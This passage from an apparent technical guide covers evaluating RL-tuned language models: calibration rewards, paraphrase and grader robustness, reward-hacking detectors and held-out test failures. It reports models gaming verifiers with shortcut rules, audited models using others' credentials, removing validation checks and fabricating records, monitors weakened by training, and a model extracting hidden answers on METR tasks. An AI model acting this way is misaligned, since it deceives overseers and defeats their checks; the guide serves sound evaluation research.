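| Fan and colleagues, correctness only | 0.20 | 0.34 |
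| Fan and colleagues, RLCR | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Fan and colleagues, CREDO | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The rows for Fan and colleagues all show results on mathematics tests after training on mathematics or code. CREDO's 0.09 comes from a single seed.

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together forces a trade-off, because the two objectives push an overconfident model's parameters in conflicting directions. But their proof holds accuracy fixed while reducing calibration error, although raising accuracy can also reduce that error. The evidence for a large loss of accuracy is also thin. In their tests, RLCR scored 7 points below GRPO on AIME24, or about two problems, but less than 1 point below it across all five benchmarks when both models had to state a confidence. Fan and colleagues found losses of 2 to 3 points, and Wang, Luo and colleagues found a small gain. Ma and colleagues'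 own method, DCPO, rewards the answer and the confidence separately, and it averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128.

### When the algorithm distorts a proper reward

Even a proper scoring rule can leave a model miscalibrated if the algorithm changes the reward before using it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithmic score, and the model gave only a probability, so it couldn't increase its reward by deliberately answering wrong. ECE was 0.29 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with PPO, RLOO, or GRPO without one of its steps, although accuracy was almost identical.

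The step that caused the trouble divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. For example, suppose an event happens 70% of the time and a group contains the predictions 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The average advantages are:

| Prediction | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.06 | −0.54 |
| 0.8 | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | +0.44 |

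GRPO reinforces the most overconfident prediction because it divides by the spread of the three scores. When the event doesn't happen, 0.9 scores much worse than 0.7, so the spread is large and dividing by it shrinks the penalty for saying 0.9. When the event does happen, the scores are close together, so dividing by their spread magnifies the modest benefit of saying 0.9.

In this experiment, every prediction in a group was scored against the same outcome. When a model answers mathematics problems, one group can contain both right and wrong answers, whose rewards are divided by the same standard deviation, so the bias may be smaller. That may be why RLCR works reasonably well with GRPO. Still, a developer who finds overconfidence after RL should rerun training without this division before concluding that the reward caused it.

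### Testing calibration once it is rewarded

Once confidence is part of the reward, calibration on the training task shows whether training worked, much as the training reward does, and is no longer a held-out test. Calibration on other tasks remains informative, and every method in the table was less well calibrated on those tasks. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that RLCR's calibration error on unfamiliar tasks is often still high.

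Averaging results across datasets can hide calibration failures even on familiar subjects, so developers should report each dataset separately. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested an RLCR model on two mathematics benchmarks. Its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on the harder one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

Developers can also check whether a model's confidence is consistent across different answers to the same question, which RLCR doesn't reward. If only one answer can be right, the model's confidence in all the different answers should add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses per question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets, although RLCR came closer than correctness-only RL. Developers can run this check without an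 answer key.

### What overconfidence says about the answers

When the reward ignores confidence, overconfidence is a side effect of training and is no evidence that the model gamed the checker. In the worked example, the 10 extra right answers are a real improvement, even though the model's confidence became less trustworthy.

Developers can sometimes correct a tuned model's confidence without retraining it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) does this using a pretrained model. This reduced ECE from 21.2% to 7.0% for GPT-4o, and from 25.2% to 5.4% for a Llama model tuned with supervised learning and DPO.

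In RLHF, the reward model scores the whole response and may give higher scores to a confident tone. Developers can test this by changing only the stated confidence in answers and scoring them again. If wrong answers score higher when they sound more certain, the reward encourages overconfidence, and a model that becomes more overconfident during training may well have learned to exploit that.

Good calibration doesn't rule out gaming either. In the coding experiment of Beigi and colleagues, the model ended up passing 86% of the training tests and 12% of the withheld ones. If such a model gave each program a confidence of 86%, it would look perfectly calibrated on average against the training tests but be 74 points overconfident against the withheld ones. A confidence reward based on a flawed checker trains the model to predict the checker's result, so developers should also measure calibration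 against the withheld score.

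## Rewording the question and reformatting the answer

A change that preserves meaning should not change the answer a model gives, the confidence it states, or the score a grader gives. A model that answers "Canberra" to "What is the capital of Australia?" should give the same answer, about as confidently, to "Which city is Australia's capital?" If it puts Canberra in a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the grader should give it the same score. Developers can test this by rewording questions for the model and reformatting answers for the grader.

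Consistency has little value by itself. A model that always answers Sydney when asked for Australia's capital is perfectly consistent, and so is a grader that gives every response 7 out of 10. These tests therefore need accompanying accuracy figures, and graders also need a test of whether they give lower scores to answers that really are worse.

### Making a paraphrase set

A paraphrase set is several wordings of one question with the same correct answer. Language models can easily write these, but some of the wordings will change the question. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a typical way to catch these errors, although its researchers used the paraphrases for training, not testing. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote candidates meant to keep the meaning and vary the sentence structure. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, discarded any whose embedding had a cosine similarity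 below 0.80 to that of the original question, then checked that the original answer options still fitted the rest. Four questions had fewer than five paraphrases left, so the researchers wrote the missing ones by hand.

Embedding similarity alone is a weak check that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. "This drug is safe for children" and "This drug is not safe for children" share almost every word, and their embeddings can be close. An entailment classifier helps because two sentences with the same meaning should each follow from the other. For a test set, it also helps to have people answer some of the paraphrases without seeing the originals. If they give a different answer or ask for a missing detail, the paraphrase has changed the question.

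### Splitting the variance

Suppose a developer picks one wording at random, samples one answer, and scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let p_w be the chance of a right answer to wording w, and let p̄ be the average over the set. The variance of the score splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_w(1 − p_w) + variance of p_w across wordings

The average is the within-wording part, which comes from sampling and also appears when a developer repeats a single prompt. The variance of p_w is the between-wording part, which comes from differences in wording.

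Take four wordings of one question and two models:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, chance of being right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Model B, chance of being right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Models A and B are both right half the time overall, so each has a total variance of 0.25. Model A always gets the same result when the wording is the same, but rewording the question can change it. Model B's results vary even when the wording is the same, and rewording the question doesn't change its chance of being right.

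Developers need several samples per wording to see this, since with only one they can't tell whether two results differ because of the wording or by chance. Even with 10 samples per wording, model B's observed success rates would have a variance of about 0.019 on average, although its true success rate is the same for every wording. Subtracting (1 − 1/W) times the average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) from the observed variance removes this error on average, where W is the number of wordings, n is the number of samples per wording, and p̂ is the observed success rate for a wording.

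Diversity collapse can move variance from the within part to the between part. Suppose that before RL a model is right with probability 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 on the four wordings, so the within part is 0.21 and the between part is 0.04. If RL makes the model always give its most likely answer, and that answer is right only for wordings 1 and 2, it becomes model A. Average accuracy is still 50%, but the between part has grown to 0.25. Lowering the temperature would do much the same without any training, so a rise in the between part doesn't prove that RL taught the model to react to wording.

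### Calibration for each wording

Now suppose both models always state 50% confidence. Each is right 50% of the time across the four wordings combined, so both have a calibration error of zero. When calibration is measured separately for each wording, model B's error is still zero, but model A's is 50 points on every wording.

The Brier score doesn't distinguish the models either, since both score 0.25. All of model B's score comes from the randomness of its answers, which no stated confidence can remove. Model A's score comes entirely from miscalibration, so model A could reduce it to zero by stating 100% on the wordings it gets right and 0% on the others.

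Agreement among repeated samples can also mislead, because model A might give the same wrong answer to wording 3 every time. Drawing the samples from all four wordings would show that its answers conflict.

Calibration is hard to judge fairly on a single question. A model sampled at temperature 0 always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so its chance of being right is either 0 or 1, and any stated confidence in between would count as miscalibration. A fairer test uses many questions written in the same few styles and measures calibration within each style. For example, a model might be right on 80% of questions in textbook language and 50% of the same questions in casual language, and state 65% confidence on all of them. Its pooled calibration error is zero, but someone who writes casually gets answers that are overconfident by 15 points.

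No published study appears to measure calibration for each wording before and after RL. The nearest work concerns supervised tuning. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares several confidence measures before and after supervised tuning, and *RoParQ* (2025) measures how consistently models answer paraphrased questions. In *RoParQ*, tuning raised the consistency score of Qwen3-4B on mathematics questions from 4.489 to 4.856. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also became more consistent on mathematics but slightly less accurate, so developers should report consistency and accuracy separately. Researchers who already compare stated confidence before and after RL could fill the gap by running the same comparison on paraphrase sets.

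### Changing the numbers in a problem

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) tests RL-tuned models on competition problems with altered numbers. It turns each problem into a template. For example, one problem asks for the area defined by ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1, and its template replaces each 1 with a variable a. The model answers up to five versions of each problem. The loose score is the model's average accuracy over the versions, and the strict score counts a problem only if the model solves every version.

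This is a different test from paraphrasing because the correct answer usually changes too. It detects whether a model has memorised an answer or depends on particular numbers. Some of the results on AMC23, in percent:

| Model | Original problems | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (no RL) | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9 | 72.0 | 57.0 |
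| Qwen2.5-32B (no RL) | 33.4 | 27.4 | 3.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 86.7 | 73.9 | 51.5 |

Yao and colleagues report in their abstract that the scores of RL-trained models fell by 47.9% on average on AMC23, and they conclude that some RL methods rely on superficial heuristics. But 47.9% is the average strict decline of all six 7B models they tested, including the one without RL, whose score fell by 94.5%. The scores of the other five fell by 38.5% on average. Both untuned models lost a larger share of their scores than any tuned model.

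Strict scores also exaggerate fragility. A model that solves each version of a problem with probability 0.8, regardless of the numbers in it, solves all five only 33% of the time. This drop comes from sampling, which belongs to the within part of the variance. The drop is proportionally larger for weaker models, so part of the untuned models' disadvantage comes from how the strict score is calculated.

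The loose score avoids this problem, and its results are mixed. Among the 7B models, the untuned one lost 14.2 points and the tuned ones lost between 1.9 and 11.2. At 32B, the untuned model lost 6.0 points, DAPO-Qwen-32B lost 6.6 and SRPO-Qwen-32B lost 12.8. The tuned models came from different groups with different training methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The results support the view that several RL-tuned models depend partly on the original numbers, but they don't show that RL caused this, since the untuned models had the same weakness.

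### When a new wording is harder

A paraphrase can keep the same correct answer but be harder to understand than the original question. A drop in accuracy then reflects both the wording and the model.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) compares the effects of different kinds of rewording, although its figures come from OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from written instructions. In 250 paired attempts for each kind, the model's success rate fell by 14.8 percentage points when the researchers swapped individual words, 28.8 points when they added typos and odd capital letters, and 48.0 points when they restructured the sentence. Testing only word swaps would therefore have made the model look far more robust than testing only restructured sentences.

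The same experiment included a version of the model trained on reworded instructions. Its success rate fell by only 2.4 points on restructured sentences, which is within the margin of error. The rewritten instructions therefore still contained what the robot needed, and faulty paraphrases didn't cause the base model's failure. Developers can run a similar check by giving both wordings to people or a stronger model. If they also do worse on the new wording, that wording is probably harder or less clear.

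The kind of rewording may matter less for language models. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that different kinds of prompt changes, including trivial ones such as replacing spaces with tabs, had largely equivalent effects and acted like noise. Rerunning the original prompt is therefore a good baseline, because some answers will change even when the prompt stays the same.

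Running the same paraphrases on the checkpoints from before and after RL helps distinguish harder wordings from fragility caused by RL. Suppose the new wordings lower accuracy from 70% to 62% before RL and from 80% to 73% after it. The new wordings are harder for both checkpoints, and RL has not made the model more fragile. If accuracy after RL had instead fallen from 80% to 60%, the difficulty of the wordings alone would be a poor explanation.

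### Renaming the objects in a problem

A developer can test some answers against a changed question without asking the model again. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a logical rule that explained the difference. A good rule might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. A model could instead write that train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound, which passes a checker that only tests whether each listed train gets the right label.

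Helff and colleagues rename every train and car, leave attributes such as colour unchanged, and check the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of train names fails because those names no longer exist. They call an answer a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one.

The renamed check works as a withheld score that needs no new answer key. It also gives cleaner evidence than most hidden tests, where an ordinary bug can make a program pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. A rule that mentions only attributes gets the same result before and after renaming, even if it is a bad rule, so only an answer that depends on the names can pass one check and fail the other. The renamed check still misses some shortcuts, such as a rule that describes each eastbound train by its exact combination of cars. That rule would pass both checks, and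 only testing it on new trains would reveal the problem.

Helff and colleagues found shortcuts in GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which they class as trained with RLVR, and none in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which they class as trained without it. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence that RLVR causes the shortcuts. Shortcuts were more common on harder problems, with 40 in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. GPT-5-mini produced 0, 32 and 84 shortcuts at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which shows that a model can take shortcuts in some settings and none in others.

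A training experiment is better evidence that the reward matters. Helff and colleagues trained two identical models with the same RLVR procedure, rewarding one with the ordinary checker and the other with the renamed check. A gap between the two scores appeared partway through training with the ordinary checker and kept growing, but it stayed near zero with the renamed check. This is the repaired-reward control in a setting where the repair is simple. All of the experiments used one kind of logic puzzle, so we don't know how often the same thing happens in mathematics or ordinary reasoning.

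### Reformatting the answer

The same principle applies to graders, including simple programs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. The researchers rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, as one might write 0.5 for 1/2. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

An error like this can make a model seem to have learned to solve more problems when only its answer format has changed. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems both before and after RL. Before RL, it writes half of its correct answers in the reference form and half in other forms, and the checker accepts 53.8% of those in other forms. It scores 30 + 0.538 × 30, or about 46%. If RL only teaches it to use the reference form, its score rises to 60%. The example is probably extreme, because it applies the worst acceptance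 rate to half of the correct answers. Rewriting a sample of each checkpoint's answers and scoring them again would show how large the effect is.

Style can also affect graders that are language models. *Know Thy Judge* tested models that judge whether responses are harmful. Small changes, such as to a response's style, raised the share of harmful responses that a judge passed as safe by as much as 24 percentage points. Suppose 20% of a model's responses are harmful both before and after RL. If the judge misses 5% of the harmful responses before RL, it reports a rate of 19%. If the model's new style makes the judge miss 29%, it reports 14.2%, and the model appears to have become safer.

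### The Evaluator Stress Test

In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) use reformatting to test for reward hacking. They reason that if a response loses its high score when its bullet points are turned into paragraphs, the model was probably exploiting the grader's formatting preferences.

For a response y with score J(y), the test works as follows:

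1. Make five versions that change only the format, for example by removing headers or turning paragraphs into bullet points, while keeping the length within 5%.
2. Make five versions that change only the content, by paraphrasing the response or extracting its key information, while keeping the format.
3. Discard versions that fail the validity checks. A version needs a cosine similarity to the original above 0.85 and an entailment probability above 0.7 in both directions. Summaries must also keep the key names and entities.
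4. Subtract the average score of the format versions from J(y) to get Δ_fmt, and the average score of the content versions from J(y) to get Δ_cnt.
5. Calculate the ratio

G = Δ_fmt / (Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The test flags the response if G is above a threshold, which Akter and colleagues set at 0.6 using human labels.

About 94% of the format versions and 92% of the content versions passed the validity checks. In a sample of 100 versions of each type, human judges agreed that the meaning was the same in 87%. The false alarm rate was 18.3% for format versions that failed the checks, compared with 6.2% for those that passed, which is good evidence that careless rewriting makes a test like this much less reliable.

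### What is wrong with the ratio

Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but it exceeds 1 in their own example of gaming. That response has a Δ_fmt of +0.31 and a Δ_cnt of −0.12, so G is 0.31/0.19, or about 1.6. In their example of a legitimate response, G is 0.08/0.23, or about 0.35.

G stays between 0 and 1 only if neither difference is negative, but Δ_cnt is negative whenever paraphrasing improves the score. The appendices don't explain how to handle this case. A chart there plots G on an axis from 0 to 1, so the software may include a step that the paper leaves out. Taking absolute values would give 0.72 for the gaming example, and replacing negative values with zero would give about 1. Both exceed the threshold, so the verdict on this response would stay the same, but other verdicts might change. For example, with the same Δ_fmt and a Δ_cnt of −0.40, the published formula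 gives about −3.4, so the test would pass a response that depends on formatting as much as the gaming example does.

The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee that if G exceeds the threshold τ, the grader overrates the response by at least τ/(1 − τ) × Δ_cnt, less some allowances for error. In the gaming example, this lower bound is 1.5 × (−0.12) = −0.18. A negative bound is no help, because it can also hold for a response the grader underrates.

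A deeper problem is that the definition calls for a change in content quality, but the content versions are paraphrases and extracts that must pass checks for having the same meaning. A good grader should score a paraphrase about the same as the original, which makes Δ_cnt close to zero. G is then close to 1 for any noticeable positive Δ_fmt, even 0.02, so the ratio can't show whether formatting matters a lot or hardly at all. Measuring sensitivity to content requires versions whose content is worse.

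### Where the reported results come from

Akter and colleagues tested their method on Llama 3 models tuned with DPO or RLHF for four tasks, including summarisation and instruction following. Three people annotated each of 1,200 instances, and 17.1% of the instances were gaming. They report that 74.2% of the instances the method flagged were gaming (precision) and that it caught 78.6% of the gaming (recall). The median warning came three checkpoints before people preferred the tuned model's responses less than half the time.

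The headline figures are the highest precision and recall among the eight combinations of task and judge, not the average. They match the row for summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge. Other tables give 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system on the same 1,200 instances. The difference is small, but developers should use the lower figures.

They also describe a system that combines the format stress test with two other detectors, a check for invalid reasoning and a tracker that detects a falling correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. Removing the stress test lowered F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694, still above the 0.534 from judging by length alone. The stress test therefore helps, but most of the system's performance doesn't depend on it.

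The early warning seems to come from the correlation tracker. In the summarisation experiment, the tracker raised an alarm at checkpoint 4 with GPT-4 as the judge and at checkpoint 3 with Llama 3. Both alarms conflict with the protocol in the appendix, which reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms until the sixth. The tracker also needs human ratings, so its warning supports keeping a withheld score, as gold reward models do in other experiments, but provides little evidence about reformatting.

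The format test is much weaker against faults that don't depend on format. In one experiment, the test by itself caught 76.4% of format-dependent gaming but only 14.2% of confident false statements, 11.7% of sycophantic agreement and 18.3% of invented citations. A grader that accepts a false statement in one format will probably accept it in another. The correlation tracker caught between 67% and 71% of the faults that don't depend on format.

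The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 annotated episodes of RL agents in games and simulations. It presents these results as a validation of the stress test, with changes to physics or observations in place of changes to format. However, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported the same precision and recall in every category for a system of six detectors. One detector compares the proxy reward with the true objective, another tracks the correlation between them, and none of the six changes the environment and scores the agent again.

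The appendix to the 2026 paper describes the same six detectors and gives the same table of results, so the RL figures don't validate the stress test. They also provide little evidence of how well such a system would work where nobody can compute the true objective, which is the usual situation with language models.

### Formatting that helps readers

When a developer removes a response's headers, the response can lose points because the headers were useful. Someone following a ten-step repair guide is better off with a numbered list than with one long paragraph. Akter and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test work less well for instruction following.

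Asking people to rate both versions helps to separate useful formatting from an exploit. If y is the original response, y′ is the reformatted one, J is the grader's score and H is a human rating on a comparable scale, then the grader's excess sensitivity is

[J(y) − J(y′)] − [H(y) − H(y′)]

Suppose the headers add 0.3 to the grader's score. If they also add 0.3 to the human ratings, the excess is zero and the reward is justified. If they add nothing to the human ratings, the whole 0.3 is a flaw that a model could exploit. Unlike G, the excess keeps the size of the effect, and it works when either difference is negative. Raters may also favour a tidy layout that doesn't help them, so for important uses it is better to test whether readers find the right information faster.

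To find out whether the model has exploited a flaw in the grader, developers need to measure the excess on responses from before and after RL. If the excess grows as the reward rises, the model has moved towards formats that the grader overrates.

### Graders that miss damaged answers

*Judge Reliability Harness* is an open-source tool for testing graders. It reformats answers to check that scores stay the same when the meaning does, and damages answers to check that scores change when the meaning changes.

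In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026) damaged answers in two benchmarks, HealthBench for medical questions and WildBench for general ones, by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting parts of the answer, or adding irrelevant text. In both benchmarks, a language model grades each answer against a list of written criteria. Reversed sentences lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect. Scores often fell by 25% only after more than 35% of the sentences had been altered.

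The lay summary of *RubricRobustness* calls this a blind spot, but for a medical answer it partly follows from the criteria. If one criterion is that the answer recommends seeing a doctor, a padded answer that does so still meets it. The grader may be applying its instructions correctly, but the instructions leave out concision. Either way, a model that learns to pad its answers during RL would lose little on such a benchmark.

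Another experiment suggests that some graders don't apply the criteria closely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations but left the conversations and responses unchanged, so the judge should have reversed its verdicts. It did so for only 16.8% of the responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. The researchers checked by hand that the new criteria were opposites. A judge that gives the same verdict under opposite criteria is probably responding to a general impression of the answer, which style can influence.

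A weak grader can react too much to wording and too little to content. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found that random synonym substitution made a grader perform worse, and that the same grader marked many irrelevant answers as partially correct. Both faults could affect the same before-and-after comparison. The score could change when RL alters the model's vocabulary and stay the same when its answers drift off the subject. Before relying on the grader, a developer can test it with little effort by damaging a few hundred responses from each checkpoint and checking that the score falls by about the same amount for both.

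## How held-out evaluations fail

Even with a reliable grader and a good control run, developers can get reassuring results from a model that behaves badly in use. The panel may not test the behaviour that went wrong, or may contain too few prompts to catch it. Tests also become less informative as developers reuse them, and a model can cheat on a test or detect that it is being tested.

### Axes nobody thought of

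A fixed panel of tests can't detect a problem it doesn't test for, such as the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that OpenAI builds its fixed tests around safety problems it already knows about and uses them to compare models and catch regressions.

OpenAI gives auditing agents a large computing budget to search for other bad behaviour. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents found models that had used someone else's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that were in the way, or fabricated records without telling the user.

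An audit can't replace a panel, because what it finds depends on the auditors' access and resources, and it doesn't show how often a problem occurs in real use. But once an audit finds a problem, developers can write a fixed test for it and run it on saved checkpoints from before and after RL, which is a good reason to keep old checkpoints.

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats coverage as a problem of incentives. In its mathematical model, an evaluator publishes a score and a developer builds the language model that maximises it. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer gains nothing by improving on other tasks, even if no test questions leak.

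If the evaluator instead keeps the tasks secret and draws one at random, the developer's best strategy is to do well on average across all the tasks it thinks might come up. These can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of, because the developer doesn't know what the evaluator's collection contains. But a developer who correctly guesses that the collection contains only mathematics will still neglect everything else, and secrecy gives the developer no reason to fix a problem that neither side has imagined.

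### Failures too rare to appear

A panel can test the right axis and still miss a rare failure. If a model fails with probability p on each prompt, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean run at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a million uses would produce 3,000 failures. A developer would need about 3 million responses without a failure to lower the upper limit to one in a million.

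Before-and-after comparisons have the same problem. Suppose RL raises the failure rate a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. A developer who runs 1,000 prompts on each checkpoint has about a 36% chance of seeing no failures on either.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure and that the prompts resemble real use. If the grader catches only half the failures, the limit doubles to 0.6%. Sampling each of ten prompts 100 times gives 1,000 responses but still covers only ten situations.

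Developers can get more from a limited testing budget by separately testing the situations where they expect failures. Suppose long sessions with tools make up 1% of use. If a test of 1,000 such sessions finds no failures, the upper bound on their failure rate is 0.3%, so they would account for at most 30 failures per million uses. The other 99% of use needs its own test, and its bound will be loose if the developer spent most of the budget on long sessions. This approach therefore saves a lot only if there is other evidence that failures are concentrated where the developer looked.

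### Behaviour that depends on the type of prompt

A larger test doesn't help if all its prompts come from the type of task used in training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues designed an experiment to show this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They gave a small Gemma model two ways of behaving. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of multiple-choice science questions, using the same questions for both labels.

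Supervised tuning on 1,500 examples taught the model to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. After this tuning, the model chose each character about half the time. The researchers then ran RL on 480 prompts, all labelled A, with a reward for correct answers:

| | After supervised tuning | After RL on A |
|---|---|---|
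| Accuracy on questions labelled A | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy on questions labelled B | 40% | 0% |

RL had made the model answer as Alice every time. A developer who tested it only on new questions labelled A would have measured a 23-point gain and missed the loss on B, however many questions they used. The model hadn't lost any knowledge of science, since the questions were the same, and it had learned little, because the original Gemma model scored 65.1% before any of this training.

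Sinha and colleagues' equation for two outcomes also applies here, with each character's share of the responses replacing an outcome's probability. Suppose Alice and Bob each start with half the responses, and Alice earns an average reward of 0.6 on A while Bob earns 0. Their advantages are +0.3 and −0.3, so the log of the ratio of Alice's share to Bob's grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. The equation doesn't depend on what either character does on B.

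The effect also appeared with 20 characters, each of which answered questions under three of six labels. RL on three of the labels raised accuracy on them to roughly 60%, while accuracy on the other three fell to zero. In another version, the labels were years, and three characters stopped answering after 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively. RL on questions labelled 2025 and then 2026 moved the model to later cutoffs, but it never answered a question labelled 2027. The design guaranteed this last result, because none of the characters answered questions labelled 2027 and RL could only shift the model among these characters.

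Accuracy on the untrained distribution also fell to zero with three other starting models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The same thing happened when Barzdukas and colleagues replaced the labels with two different sets of questions, so the effect doesn't depend on an artificial marker. However, the researchers had deliberately taught the model these characters. The experiment shows that RL can select conditional behaviour that is already present, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such behaviour.

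The best precaution is to hold out whole types of task as well as individual questions. Developers can also write the same question in two formats, one that looks like the training data and one that looks like a real request, and test the model on both formats before and after RL. If the gap in scores between the formats grows, the improvement may not carry over to users. Barzdukas and colleagues also suggest keeping dates out of task prompts where possible, so that a model has fewer clues about whether a task is newer than its training.

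### Using one test many times

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and picks the one that scores highest on a 500-item test. The standard error of each score is √(0.80 × 0.20/500), or about 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors, or 3.3 points, above the true accuracy.

Checkpoints from one training run usually make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this inflation. If their errors have correlation r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r), which would bring it to about 1.7 points at r = 0.75. Choosing the checkpoint with half of the 500 items and reporting its score on the other half would remove the inflation but raise the standard error of each score to about 2.5 points.

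A test can stop being held out if developers use it to choose checkpoints, add its measure to the reward (as some do with calibration), or gradually learn what it contains from repeated results. Truong and colleagues study this leakage by extending their model to many rounds of testing. In each round, the evaluator draws k tasks, publishes the results and shows the developer which tasks were drawn.

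Using more tasks makes each score more precise, since the variance of the score is about σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on single tasks. It also reveals more. If there are N possible tasks, then after t rounds the model's upper limit on the harm from specialising in the test is proportional to

kt / (kt + N)

With 400 possible tasks, drawing 4 per round brings this to 9% of its maximum after ten rounds. Drawing 32 per round brings it to 44%, but cuts the standard error by almost two-thirds.

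Truong and colleagues propose continually widening the test. New questions of the same kind prevent memorisation, but the developer still learns which kinds of task matter. An evaluator can use user reports or systematic audits to find areas the test neglects, then shift part of the test towards them in each round. If the evaluator shifts a tenth of the test each time, what the developer learned earlier becomes outdated, and the limit on the harm from leakage stays near the level it reaches after ten rounds.

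They also give a formula for the best number of tasks per round, where ρ is the share of the test that changes:

k = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ)

This formula is much less useful than the general advice because it comes from adding a variance to a share, so the answer depends on the units. With N = 400 and ρ = 0.1, a σ of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives k = 2. Writing the same scores as percentages makes σ 30, and the formula then gives the largest possible number of tasks.

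A simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, supports the advice. The simulated evaluator could test only four of eight skills. Without widening, the developer's choices drifted further from what society needed over the rounds, and faster when k was larger. With widening, the gap grew at first and then shrank. No real developer took part, so the simulation can't show how strongly companies respond to such incentives.

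Widening a test is slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from checking whether it is any good.

### Graders that share the reward's blind spots

A held-out evaluation is useful only if it can catch what the reward misses. Suppose a reward model and a held-out grader each miss 10% of flawed responses. If their errors are independent, the held-out grader catches 90% of the flawed responses that the reward model misses. But if their errors overlap so much that the held-out grader also misses 80% of those responses, it catches only 20%.

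Checking the held-out grader's overall accuracy before RL wouldn't reveal this, because its miss rate is 10% in both cases. RL then makes the responses that fool the reward model more common. As these come to make up most of the flawed responses, the second grader's miss rate could rise from 10% towards 80%.

Before training, developers can collect responses that people have labeled as flawed, select the ones the reward model scored well, and count how many of those the held-out grader also missed. They can reduce this overlap by choosing a different kind of grader. A program that runs code on new inputs will probably make different mistakes from a language model that reads the code, whereas two models trained on the same human labels may well share many errors.

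A low overlap at the start may not last. In July 2026, researchers who trained one model in one coding environment reported that training against one monitor (a grader that looks for misbehaviour) can weaken other monitors that training never used. The held-out grader is therefore worth checking against new human labels at several checkpoints, without using the results to steer training.

### Cheating on the test itself

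Models can also get a high score on a held-out test by exploiting a flaw in it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran into this in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) reports that it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

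| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

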